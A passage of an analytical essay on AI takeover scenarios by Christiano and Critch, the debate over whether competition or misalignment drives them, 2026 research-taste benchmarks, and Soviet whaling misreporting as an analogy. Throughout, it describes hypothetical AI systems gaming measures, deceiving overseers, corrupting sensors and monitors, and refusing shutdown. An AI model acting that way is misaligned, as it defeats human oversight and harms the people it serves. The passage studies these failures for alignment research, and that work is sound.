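In 2021 Christiano published a second story, in which society handles AI more competently than he expects, but the technical problem is somewhat harder and the outcome is worse than he expects.

The story begins with an economic boom in which AI systems run factories, warehouses and investment funds, and design the next generation of AI systems. Soon nobody can tell whether one robot design is better than another, so people judge the designs by their results. Shareholders get paid, customers like the products, and cities stay safe in simulated wars.

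Early on, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as reassuring messages still come out of it. People fix each failure sensibly. They penalize an adviser if a fraud comes to light later, use the corrected accounts, and check on the city by satellite. Then they audit the auditors and add more cameras, until any machine that tampered with one camera would be seen on a hundred others.

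These fixes work for a long time. When a machine would cause a visible disaster, other machines predict the bad reports and prevent them. The factories mostly make parts for other factories, and the safeguards become as hard to understand as everything else. Some AI watchdogs always warn of danger and others always reassure, depending on how people trained them, so people can no longer use their warnings to judge whether there is danger. Eventually the machines take control of the sensors and data centres, fill the records with good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

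Competition plays a larger part in the 2021 story than in the 2019 one. The American defence establishment wants the country's boom to be at least as fast as China's. For a time people still understand enough to shut everything down, and many are frightened, but a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant. They also strongly prefer safety rules that don't make the country less competitive.

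Andrew Critch, an AI researcher whose similar story had prompted Christiano to post this one, asked which of the machines were misaligned. Christiano answered that all of them were. Each looks for plans whose results humans will judge to be good in hindsight, and together they succeed in producing a world that looks good in hindsight. No machine tries to help people and fails because of how it interacts with the others.

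For example, the adviser invests in the Ponzi scheme even though it can predict that its client will be unhappy to learn the truth months later. An aligned watchdog would explain the danger as well as it could and suggest policies to avoid it, but the watchdogs in the story say whatever their training rewarded.

Christiano thought that, besides building better AI, people might have avoided the outcome by foreseeing it and making deals to prevent it, or by having a competent world government. He considered the machines' goals one of the least realistic parts of the story, because they were such natural extensions of the machines' training. Machines with some other goal would probably conspire against people much earlier, but the failure would still come from what individual systems were trying to do.

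### Why people can't simply stop delegating

In 2021, Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Christiano why it would be hard for people to take work back from AI systems that served them badly. Christiano gave two reasons.

One is that people would have nobody else to give the work to. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, anyone who opts out is at a serious disadvantage, and Christiano said that this "might be a very hard coordination problem". Like the car-seat makers, firms might prefer to go back to human managers together, but a firm that did so alone would lose business.

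The AI systems could also prevent people from giving the work to someone else. Christiano imagines 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems, each about as capable as a person. If the systems turned out to be bad employees, they might have seized the means of replacing them, which would be a far greater loss than a little embezzlement. He expects AI systems to run most of the armies that matter.

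An agreement among all firms and governments would deal with the first problem, though everyone would still have to accept a poorer economy. It would do little about the second once the systems were strong enough to resist. Coordination therefore helps most early, when people may not yet see a reason for it. Christiano expects that, by default, people won't push back very hard. They will be like someone who is extremely rich on paper and gives orders to subordinates, but nothing ever happens and they can't work out whom to hold responsible.

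Handing over the monitoring is not necessarily a mistake. Christiano said in the 2023 talk that even in his optimistic futures, AI systems would mostly be monitoring other AI systems, and that acting together they would be able to take over but wouldn't want to.

### The gap in 2026

If Christiano was right about machine learning, AI should be better at work with quick, measurable results than at work that needs judgment. AI research is a good place to look for this gap, because people would need that research to repair bad measures.

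*TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark from P-Zero Research, covers the measurable side. It gives a model one of eight open-ended AI research problems and lets it run experiments, using the results of each to try to raise its score. P-Zero recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt at each problem. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, so it needed a little under half as much to reach the same result. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times, but even the low end is above the experts. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

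Choosing which research to do is harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments and pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, or on about 55 pairs, compared with the 46 expected by chance. Chance could explain the results of almost all the models, including some that were among the best at other tasks.

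The test is small, and each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. A commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

A similar pattern appears when models generate research ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who judged the work without knowing who had written it rated the proposals unlike any human paper lowest, which suggests that the models hadn't simply found good ideas that people had missed.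 Overall, the models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and trailed furthest in expected success.

A reviewer can judge presentation at once, while finding out whether a project succeeds may take years, so this is roughly the gap Christiano predicted. The three benchmarks use different tasks and models, so they can't show exactly how wide the gap is or whether it is growing. Better benchmark scores wouldn't prove that it had closed, either. *TASTE* has to use human preferences as its standard because nobody can directly measure which safety proposal is better. A model trained to score well on it could learn to recognize good research, or only what researchers like.

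### The two tests

The 2019 story fails the single-actor test. If everyone in the world were one actor, that actor would want less crime but would still see only the complaints. It would still come to depend on AI systems, scored by some measure, to make repairs, and those systems would still have reasons to resist reform. The actor could slow down without falling behind anyone, which could be valuable if it used the time to learn how to build aligned systems.

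It is harder to judge whether the 2021 story depends on rivalry, because rivalry there takes away a real chance to stop. A single actor could shut the factories down while it still understood them, but it might not, since people in the story have better homes and products and the reports they see show no harm. If it kept the factories running, the machines would have the same reason to corrupt the sensors. The harm could therefore occur with only one actor, though rivalry makes it considerably more likely.

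Both stories pass the aligned-systems test if "users" means the people the systems are supposed to serve. A police system that did what residents wanted would prevent crimes and tell residents about its failures. A financial adviser that did what its client wanted would stay out of the Ponzi scheme.

The result is less clear if the police system's user is a chief whose job depends on the complaint figures. A system that does what that chief wants might make the form longer. Christiano's stories are mostly about a different failure, in which the systems' own clients get something they would have rejected if they had understood it.

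## Andrew Critch's Production Web and the dispute over its cause (2021)

In a LessWrong post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch told a story that ends much as Christiano's do, with people unable to stop the machines that run their economy. But Critch put most of the blame on competition between companies, and he expected the same ending even if each company's AI served its owners fairly well. In the comments, Christiano and others objected that the AI systems in the story were plainly misaligned. Much of the argument was about the two tests, though nobody used those terms.

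### The story

Several technology companies sell a "management assistant", software that studies a company's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work, even settling quarrels among the staff. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through almost every industry.

The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they trade more and more with one another. Some supply materials, others put up buildings or run utilities, and a new kind of manufacturer can build almost anything with robots. Critch calls this group the Production Web. Together, its members need nothing from outside companies. One member then automates engineering, including work on the management software. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

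At first people benefit greatly, because the web sells them plentiful goods at very low prices. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Even worried board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The courts are little help, because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, who are still getting low prices.

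Eventually everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing the wrong goals. By then people depend on the web for their basic needs, and its facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, until no humans are left.

### A process that doesn't depend on who takes part

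Critch calls the competitive pressure in this story a *robust agent-agnostic process*, meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because people change places along the way, and whoever is in front chooses the path.

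Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere might be easier than keeping one member away from that restaurant. Critch suspected that some AI risks are similar. Aligning or shutting down one system or company would not stop the process, and might even be harder than changing the structure all the companies work within.

Critch told the story in several versions to show how little the details matter. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep the web's business, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and those countries' economies boom. Stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. When some citizens ask for a shutdown, their governments find that it would take a civil war.

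The fastest version begins with software agents that broker deals in a new digital currency. Within a year they are building 100,000 free houses a day. House prices fall, and the agents give many homeowners cars or yachts to keep them from calling for regulation. In the second year the agents start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

In every version of the story, automation increases, humans lose all control, and the result is human extinction. Critch described competitive pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects changes in temperature. A company that keeps its human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and it doesn't matter which company replaces its managers first. He counted Alexander's ascended economy as an earlier description of such a process, and more than one colleague had told him that the Production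 Web reminded them of Moloch.

In every version, each company's objective, which Critch loosely describes as "maximizing production", is really an opaque network of parameters that came out of tuning and training for productive business practices. He varies who automates what, when, and how governments respond, without changing the AI systems' objectives. The comparison supports his claim that it doesn't matter who goes first, but it can't show that the ending would be the same if those objectives matched the owners'.

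### Why would a loyal company abandon its shareholders?

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the comments that the failures in Critch's story happened because the management assistants were not aligned with their own users, which is the ordinary alignment problem. Kosoy granted that systems loyal to different people might still deal badly with each other, but said those people could ask their systems to design more cooperative ones.

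Christiano asked why any company would try to maximize production if its systems were aligned with its shareholders. He expected aligned companies to automate just as fast, join the same network of trade and invest just as much. Competition explains why they would all produce a great deal, but not what becomes of the proceeds. People today also work and save under competitive pressure, and what they make mostly ends up as things people want. If oxygen ran short, Christiano would expect aligned machines to work as hard to secure it as the machines in the story work to secure electricity.

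Another commenter doubted that companies aim to benefit their shareholders even now. In the commenter's view, they aim to raise the share price, which is only a proxy for shareholders' welfare, since a high share price doesn't help a shareholder who can't breathe. That is a reason to worry about the goals people will give their AI systems, but it doesn't depend on rivalry.

In Critch's answer, an automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board, which corrects decisions that have strayed from what it wants. These meetings take time, and companies that skip them move faster, so the board tells the system to act without it. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can stop alone without falling behind, and antitrust law may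 hinder an agreement between them.

This is a real multipolar trap. The boards are in the position of the car-seat makers, with meetings in place of safety checks.

Critch also preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, not as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, while 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is far from 1 (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). Alexander's hundred layers of companies lose touch with human customers in the same way. Small errors compound like this only if nobody corrects them, and the meetings are there to correct them. Rivalry removes that correction and lets the errors accumulate, so Critch's two answers support each other.

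Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he thought the chief executive Critch described was misaligned by any standard. He wrote that a system that keeps its board content while drifting ever further from what the board wants is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". So is one that takes people's property and won't return it when they ask, or one that behaves well only when someone can check and knows that its other actions will lead to people's deaths. These are the failures that alignment research is meant to prevent.

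Christiano is right about the end of the story, but the beginning is less clear. A chief executive that misjudges its board's wishes because nobody has time to correct it could still be trying to do what the board wants, which would make it intent-aligned by Christiano's definition. Skipped meetings could explain many bad decisions of this kind, but not why the machines keep running after everyone has asked them to stop. An executive trying to do what its board wants would give up control when asked, however many meetings it had missed.

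One commenter suggested that Critch and Christiano were picturing systems that take different amounts of work to correct. If a small team can fix a system in a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned, and competition is what stops the team from fixing it. If each correction takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the main problem is the system itself. The commenter also thought Critch's view allowed for safety if strong institutions kept constant watch over imperfect systems indefinitely. In Christiano's second story, people try this and it eventually fails.

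### Would the great powers step in?

Carl Shulman focused on governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. They held an even larger share of the AI and computing industries. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons.

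If AI systems were aligned with their users at least well enough not to lie about an approaching catastrophe, they would tell the leaders of the great powers that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including the leaders. A bargain would be feasible because only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could slow down considerably and still be ahead of everyone else. Shulman thought this would be more like avoiding nuclear war than like fighting climate change, where each country can hope that others will bear the cost.

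He conceded that his argument would weaken if AI let small companies or countries match the superpowers before anyone could block them. He also conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He agreed with Critch that competition matters, since it is the main reason people would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, but he thought reasonably good alignment between each system and its user would remove most of the risk.

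Another commenter tried to construct a scenario in which loyal AIs cause a catastrophe. Two countries hand military decisions to systems that are bad at bargaining. Each system recommends a hair-trigger threat to deter the other side and assures its government in good faith that this is safe. Then something sets off the threats, and the war moves too fast for people to intervene. Shulman replied that systems good enough for anyone to trust with nuclear weapons should also be able to forecast such a war. The commenter wasn't sure, because leaders who had seen a system do well in other fields might wrongly assume it was good at this too.

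This shows more clearly than the Production Web that loyalty alone would not prevent every harm. A single world government would have nobody to threaten. However, the aligned-systems test assumes competent systems, and the two disagreed about whether competent systems would still end up in such a war.

In reply to Shulman, Critch estimated at least a 10 percent chance that, during this century, two or more cultures would each keep loosening their control over AI until humanity died out without anyone intending it. He put the chance of a single power or system taking over the world at about 3 percent at most. Both figures were well below what he would have said three years earlier, because AI researchers had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

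### Changes too slow to set off an alarm

In Shulman's account, governments act because they can see an emergency, but Critch thought the change might never look like one. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture develops that cares more about efficient business. Each step is too small to prompt the leaders of A and B to negotiate. In time the subculture dominates A and makes it more productive than B. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders can no longer control the subculture, so B lets a similar one grow.

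Christiano asked why the subculture should win, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest their money and build up influence for later. Critch answered that the easiest way for them to do so would often be to copy the subculture's companies or buy shares in them, which would spread the subculture further. He also thought that groups with one simple shared value, such as gaining power, would find it easier to cooperate than groups with many values.

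For this last point he drew on Wei Dai, who had argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that copies of a single AI could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now, because copies all loyal to one person have little trouble coordinating. The advantage goes to whoever is most unified, which could include one person with ordinary human values.

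Christiano did not see how the argument applied to the Production Web, whose companies compete with each other. If the United States and China both had widget industries, then on Critch's account the two industries would cooperate better than the two countries do. But an American company that gave its methods to Chinese rivals for free would lose out to one that sold them, and selling them would also be better for the United States. Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less when it suited both. They could, but ordinary profit-seeking companies would make the same deal, so it gives no special advantage to companies that value production for its own sake.

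### How fast do spenders lose ground?

This came from a disagreement about quantities. Christiano thought that people who spend part of their income on things they value would lose ground to those who only accumulate, but extremely slowly. He wrote that if the average owner saves 99 percent of their income and one owner saves 95 percent, that owner's share of the economy "will have fallen by about half" by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

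The fall is actually smaller. Suppose all wealth earns the same return, *r*, and each owner continuously reinvests a fraction *s* of the income. An owner's wealth then grows at the rate *rs*. If the average owner reinvests 99 percent and the economy grows by a factor *G*, the wealth of an owner who reinvests a fraction *s* grows by a factor of *G*^(*s*/0.99), and that owner's share of the economy changes by a factor of *G*^(*s*/0.99 − 1). For *G* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.95, the share changes by a factor of 0.69, so it falls by about a third. It would fall by half if the owner reinvested about 91.5 percent.

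| Income saved | Growth of the owner's wealth | Part of the original share left |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000-fold | 1.00 |
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 0.69 |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 0.43 |
| 75% | 1,100-fold | 0.11 |
| 50% | 105-fold | 0.01 |

Someone who saves 95 percent of their income spends five times the fraction that the average owner does and still keeps most of their original share. Someone who saves half, which would be remarkably thrifty today, keeps about a hundredth of it.

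Even the person who saves half ends up about 105 times richer than at the start. That is plenty for buying goods that factories can make more of, but the supply of land is fixed. If the price of land rises in step with the whole economy, this person can afford only about a hundredth as much of it as before. Food on Alexander's island of rats was limited in the same way.

Christiano thought other forces would far outweigh the effect of saving. Taxes already move much more money than this from people who save a lot to people who save little. He saw more danger in a war between high-saving and low-saving countries, or in a race into space, where nobody's property would be secure.

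For the very long run, he cited Shulman's argument about two civilizations that spread between the stars. One wants to fill the universe with happy lives and the other only wants to spread. The first can build the same fast probes as the second, with added instructions to fill the territory with happy lives once the race is over. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow a probe by one part in a trillion, which over ten billion light-years would leave it a hundredth of a light-year behind. The argument works only because the race ends, since the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. If there were always more to claim, even that tiny handicap would eventually be decisive.

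Critch agreed that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but he worried that in the early years, companies that ignored human values could quickly outcompete the others.

The savings example leaves out a problem for his boards because it assumes that everyone earns the same return. A company that holds slow meetings may earn less. If its owners reinvest as much as everyone else but earn half the usual return, 10,000-fold growth leaves them with 10,000^(−0.5), or a hundredth, of their original share. That is about as bad as saving only half. They could avoid the loss by moving their money into faster companies, which would be safe as long as those companies paid them when they asked. Otherwise, the owners would have to give up control or accept a shrinking share.

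So competition barely threatens a value that hardly slows growth, or one that people can put off until they are rich. It can destroy a value that slows growth and that people need constantly, such as breathable air. How much keeping human control slows growth depends heavily on alignment, since people with trustworthy systems can delegate without giving anything up. Christiano similarly thought the pressures Critch described were too weak to matter before the end of time, unless aligning each system with its user turned out to be hard.

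### Either remedy or both?

Rohin Shah summarized Critch's story together with Christiano's second one and found them quite similar, except that Critch's presents the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano's as a failure of intent alignment. Shah thought neither story would be very plausible if either failure were absent or much less severe, and Critch agreed.

Rival car-seat firms that rely on a misleading measure need both remedies. If Shah is right about the Production Web, either remedy would be enough there, and people could choose the easier one. Shah guessed that technical researchers could do slightly more good by working on alignment, but he thought each person's interest in the subject mattered more.

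His judgment seems right for alignment. Systems that did what their owners wanted would warn them, pay them and stop when told to, so the Production Web passes the aligned-systems test. It probably also passes the single-actor test, though less clearly than the case of two rival owners without a gauge. A single owner of all the companies would have no competitors to keep up with, so it could take time for board meetings and shut the machines down while that was still possible. But, as in Christiano's second story, an owner who was getting richer might see no reason to shut them down in time.

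### What Critch changed later

Critch retold the story in 2023 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI. *TASRA* places it under "diffusion of responsibility", the heading for harms that no single group is mainly accountable for. In this version, instead of maximizing production, the companies pursue a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status, which their AI systems have learned by imitating human business leaders.

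This partly answers Christiano's question about where the companies' goals come from. It also makes the systems more obviously misaligned, because a leader's past decisions are an imperfect proxy for what the leader wants and a worse one for what shareholders or the public want. Critch and Russell wrote that once the web could supply itself, neither production nor consumption gave its companies an incentive to protect human well-being. An aligned company wouldn't need such an incentive, so Christiano's objection still applies.

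The ending is a little more hopeful. People must decide together when and how to shut the web down, and in the best case they manage it, though doing so causes decades of economic disruption and possibly famine. Critch and Russell compared this kind of dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees until they can no longer digest anything else, and so have to protect the trees.

By October 2024 Critch was much more pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he put the chance that humanity would survive the development of AI at about 15 percent. He gave a 35 percent chance that humanity would die out because people lost control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. He gave another 50 percent to extinction through a slower process he called industrial dehumanization, in which people keep control at first, then gradually hand the economy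 over to machines, and the last humans die between 2040 and 2050.

Critch also explained the slower process differently, still giving competition a part but now stressing that some people are willing to let machines replace humanity, an attitude he called successionism. From conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he estimated that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, would accept human extinction for the sake of other goals. Obedient AI would not solve this problem, because the systems would be obeying these people.

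Unlike the 2021 version, this version fails the aligned-systems test. The single-actor test has no clear answer, because some people, the successionists, want an outcome that would kill everyone else. Since they get what they want, this version isn't a pure coordination failure either.

Critch proposed that the world agree to protect industries that serve humans and not machines, such as healthcare, farming and education. He had started a healthcare company himself. One commenter replied that the people who hold most economic and political power would strongly oppose extinction, so the hard part would be getting them to agree that it was coming and how to prevent it. Another asked how humans could keep such protections in place once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they couldn't, and would have to keep some of that power to survive.

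## Soviet whaling: rivalry between fleets and a plan target within one state

Critch's and Christiano's economies are imaginary, but twentieth-century whaling really did combine a race between rivals with a misleading measure, without any AI. Several countries sent fleets to the Antarctic to compete for a shared quota. The Soviet Union was one of them, and it also ran its fleets by a production plan based on the weight of whales killed. Soviet whalers killed almost 180,000 more whales than they reported and threw much of the catch back into the sea.

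### The race for a shared quota

In 1946, 15 nations signed a convention on whaling, and the International Whaling Commission they set up limited the total Antarctic catch for each season, measured in blue whale units. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, which were assumed to yield about the same amount of oil. The unit was introduced in 1931 to keep too much oil from reaching the market. Some species had their own rules, but otherwise whalers could fill the quota with any mix of species, however rare. A crew could get as many units from one of the last blue whales in an area as from six sei whales.

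The convention forbade dividing the quota into national shares, and the season closed once the fleets' combined catch reached the quota. Members of the commission called the result "the Whaling Olympics", according to the marine biologists Ivashchenko and Clapham in *Too Much Is Never Enough*.

Suppose 20 equally fast fleets share a limit of 15,000 units, so that each gets 750. If one fleet buys more catcher boats and hunts 20 percent faster, it gets about 891 units and each of the others gets about 743. If they all buy the boats, each gets 750 again but has more boats to pay for and a season a sixth shorter, so a single owner of all 20 fleets would not have bought them.

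In this example the fleets kill 15,000 units' worth of whales whether they race or not, so racing wastes money without killing more whales. The real stocks collapsed because the limit was too high, and rivalry helped to keep it high. Any member could object to a decision within 90 days and then ignore it, so a lower limit needed the consent of every whaling nation, and nations that had paid for large fleets wanted a catch big enough to keep them busy. In 1954 the commission's scientists recommended 14,500 units, but the commission refused to lower the limit even from 15,500 to 15,000. Four years later the scientists suggested 10,000, and the limit was 15,000. During a quarrel over national shares, Norway and the Netherlands left the convention for a few years, and countries set their own limits.

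The five main whaling nations finally agreed on shares in 1962, outside the convention, but by then far fewer whales were left. The limit fell to 9,000 units for the 1963–64 season and 4,500 two years later. According to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Whaling*, the quota system had barely reduced the number of whales killed from pre-war levels.

The race was a trap for countries that hoped to still be whaling in 20 years, but the Dutch may not have been among them. They held up the agreement on shares over as little as 10 units, won 900, and caught 457 the next season. Historians quoted by Ivashchenko and Clapham thought the Dutch wanted no agreement at all, so that their one whaling company could keep hunting without limits for as many seasons as possible. If so, a smaller catch by everyone would not have suited them.

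### What the Soviet fleets hid

The Soviet Union had one Antarctic fleet until 1959 and four by 1961. It accepted a 20 percent share of the quota, but in the 1962–63 season it took 4,353 of the 12,844 units caught, or 34 percent. In 1966 it agreed to a quota of 1,067 units for three fleets. One of them, the *Sovetskaya Rossiya*, took about 1,018 units the following season.

These figures come from records that the Soviet government kept secret. Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, describe how an officer on each factory ship, together with the ship's inspector, deleted catch entries for protected and undersized whales or changed them to show legal ones. The altered figures went abroad. The rules required scientists to destroy the original record cards, but a biologist named Dmitriy Tormosov secretly kept more than 57,000 of them. After the Soviet Union fell,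 researchers used these and other papers to reconstruct the true catch.

| Soviet Antarctic catch, 1946–86 | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |
| All species, including others | 185,768 | 338,336 |

In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed another 194,177 whales but reported 169,615. Across the two oceans, they killed 532,513 whales and left 177,130 unreported. Ivashchenko and Clapham's summary gives totals of 534,119 and 178,726, which are less than 1 percent higher than the sums of their own species figures.

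The net figure understates the misreporting because it subtracts whales the fleets invented from whales they concealed. The fleets reported more fin whales than they killed, because the invented ones could account for products that came from protected species. When each species is counted separately, the fleets concealed at least 190,000 whales and invented about 13,000.

Even the whales the fleets did report were often caught illegally. One fleet's inspectors wrote in 1966 that 4,391 of its 6,006 catches broke the rules. In the North Pacific, the fleets killed large numbers of small female sperm whales but reported males. These false figures misled the international commission, though not Moscow, and the commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males. It lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, which the Soviet fleets had already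 depleted.

### A plan that counted weight

The State Planning Committee in Moscow set production targets for whaling, as it did for every other industry. Crews who met the target earned a bonus of 25 percent of their pay, and those who beat it by 20 percent earned a bonus of 60 percent. Meat, bone meal and other products had separate targets, but the main target was for gross output, the total weight of the whales caught. Crews estimated this weight from each animal's length.

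Ivashchenko and colleagues trace this measure to the ministry's practice of reviewing whaling together with fishing. It works well enough for fish, because a catch weighs about the same before and after processing. But a whale that rotted while a boat towed it in still counted in full. Crews measured such whales and sometimes pushed them straight back into the sea. When they caught many whales, they stripped the blubber from fresh ones and dumped the rest of the carcass.

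In 1961–62 the *Sovetskaya Rossiya* recorded 141,939 tons of whale and about 39,000 tons of products, or 27 percent of the whales' weight. The remainder wasn't all waste, because boiling and drying remove water. Still, the figure is consistent with an estimate by Alfred Berzin, a biologist who sailed with the fleets, that Soviet whalers used barely 30 percent of each whale while the Japanese used 90 percent (Homans, 2013, *The Vanishing*). In 1964 another fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*, beat its gross output target by 16 percent but produced only 81 percent of the planned food-grade blubber, along with more than three times the planned amount of the best industrial grade.

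The targets also rose from year to year. When a planner bases next year's target on this year's result, each success makes the next one harder, which economists call the ratchet effect. The *Sovetskaya Rossiya* fleet had a target of 128,500 tons for 1961–62 and beat it by about 10 percent. Its next target was 138,150 tons, so repeating the same catch would have beaten it by less than 3 percent. The fleet produced 153,985 tons. The ministry then nearly doubled the North Pacific part of the fleet's target, from 12,320 to 24,150 tons.

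If the target always equalled the previous year's output, a crew would have to catch 20 percent more each year to keep earning the larger bonus, or about two and a half times as much after five years. No whale population could sustain that. Fleets seldom beat the target by 20 percent. Ivashchenko and colleagues found only one case in the reports they examined, though the later paper mentions another.

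A ratchet also gives people a reason to hold back, or at least to appear to. According to one account that Ivashchenko and colleagues quote, crews on one fleet in the 1970s would kill three minke whales and report two larger ones, carefully adjusting their figures so that the ministry wouldn't set a higher target the following year. So the plan encouraged crews to kill more whales and also made its own measure less reliable.

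### Was the Soviet state one actor?

On paper, Soviet whaling was a single enterprise. The state owned every fleet, and Ivashchenko and Clapham compare it to one gigantic corporation. Like the owner of the two car-seat firms, the planner relied on an imperfect measure. It wanted useful products but measured output by weight, so the fleets delivered weight. This measure was also slow to show the damage to whale stocks, because the plan didn't track how many whales were left. Soviet catches of sperm whales in the North Pacific rose from 3,269 in 1961 to 15,205 in 1966 as the state sent more ships, even though the stocks were shrinking.

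Moscow had every chance to know that its plan target was a faulty measure. The fisheries ministry received the true catch figures, along with yearly reports in which scientists warned that the whales were disappearing. Berzin (2008), in *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, says that nobody answered the warnings and that officials probably never read most of them. Some scientists complained directly to the fisheries minister, Aleksandr Ishkov. One told him that their grandchildren would live in a world without whales. According to Homans, Ishkov replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job."

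That answer suggests a different reading, in which the state was made up of people who each had something to lose. Whaling jobs paid unusually well, and a crew member with poor results could be out of work the next season. Captains risked demotion, and they also had the example of Aleksandr Dudnik, a celebrated whaling captain who missed his targets in 1937. The secret police arrested him the next year as a supposed Japanese agent. The inspectors meant to enforce the international rules worked for the same ministry as the whalers and shared in all their bonuses.

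The ministry itself sent conflicting messages. In 1968 the *Dalniy Vostok* received two telegrams at the same time. In one, a senior official said that hunting illegal whales was unacceptable. The other contained a proposal to add 12,000 tons to the plan. The inspectors strictly warned the captains, the captains began to avoid nursing females, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. Eventually the ministry told the inspectors and the fleet's managers to work together and meet the target unconditionally.

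Soviet fleets hunted the same stocks and competed with each other for the largest catch, in a smaller version of the Whaling Olympics between countries. A captain who spared a humpback was therefore probably leaving it for another Soviet captain.

Even the people at the top faced competition, just as Alexander's king would, because he would have to keep his generals and officials happy. Ishkov had to satisfy his superiors, who were competing with the capitalist world to have the largest of everything. The Soviet Union built the two largest whaling factory ships in history.

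Tormosov offered Homans a third explanation, that the aim was to get a share of the whales before they were gone and that nobody meant the industry to last. If that is right, the planners chose fast depletion in response to foreign rivals and were not misled. Officials told doubters that some other fleet would kill any whale they spared. That is plausible for fin whales, which everyone was hunting, but it is a poor excuse for killing more than 3,000 southern right whales, which no country was allowed to hunt. It also doesn't explain throwing most of a carcass away.

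The fleets pursued weight because the plan measured it, and career incentives explain why nobody changed the measure when the reports came in. Both seem necessary to the explanation. The single-actor test is therefore harder to apply here than to the car seats, because the result depends on what the imaginary actor knows. An actor with everyone's shared wishes would surely have cut the targets if it had read the secret reports, but if it saw only the tonnage, it would have kept raising them until the ships came back half empty.

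Soviet whaling also shows that common ownership isn't enough to make a group one actor. It is better to treat a group as many actors if any member can gain from an outcome that the group as a whole would reject. By that standard, the Soviet state was many actors, and so are most companies and governments.

### If the crews had been AI systems

Any account of what AI would have changed is inference. If AI systems had replaced the crews, captains and inspectors, they would have had no bonuses to earn and no prison to fear, so they could have reported every whale accurately without worrying about next year's target. Much of the strategic behavior inside the state would have disappeared, unless developers brought it back by rewarding the systems for tonnage during training, which can create the same incentive as a bonus.

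A planner who looked only at gross output would still ask for it, and tireless AI crews would supply it sooner. Foreign fleets would still hunt the same whales. The systems would also have to take orders from someone. If that was Ishkov, systems that did what he wanted would have helped him meet the plan and keep his job. His own scientists had already told him that the whales were running out, as an honest AI inspector could have done.

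## One developer, one AI system and one reward

Soviet whaling combined a bad measure with several kinds of rivalry, so we can't tell from it how much damage the measure would have done alone. A mathematical model can leave the rivals out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) sets out the model behind Neth's example of happiness and beauty. The model has one human, who can change the world only through one robot.

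### One human, one robot and a budget

As in that example, resources are limited and the robot's proxy leaves out some of the attributes the human cares about. True utility increases whenever any attribute does, and the robot uses any available means to push the proxy as high as the resources allow.

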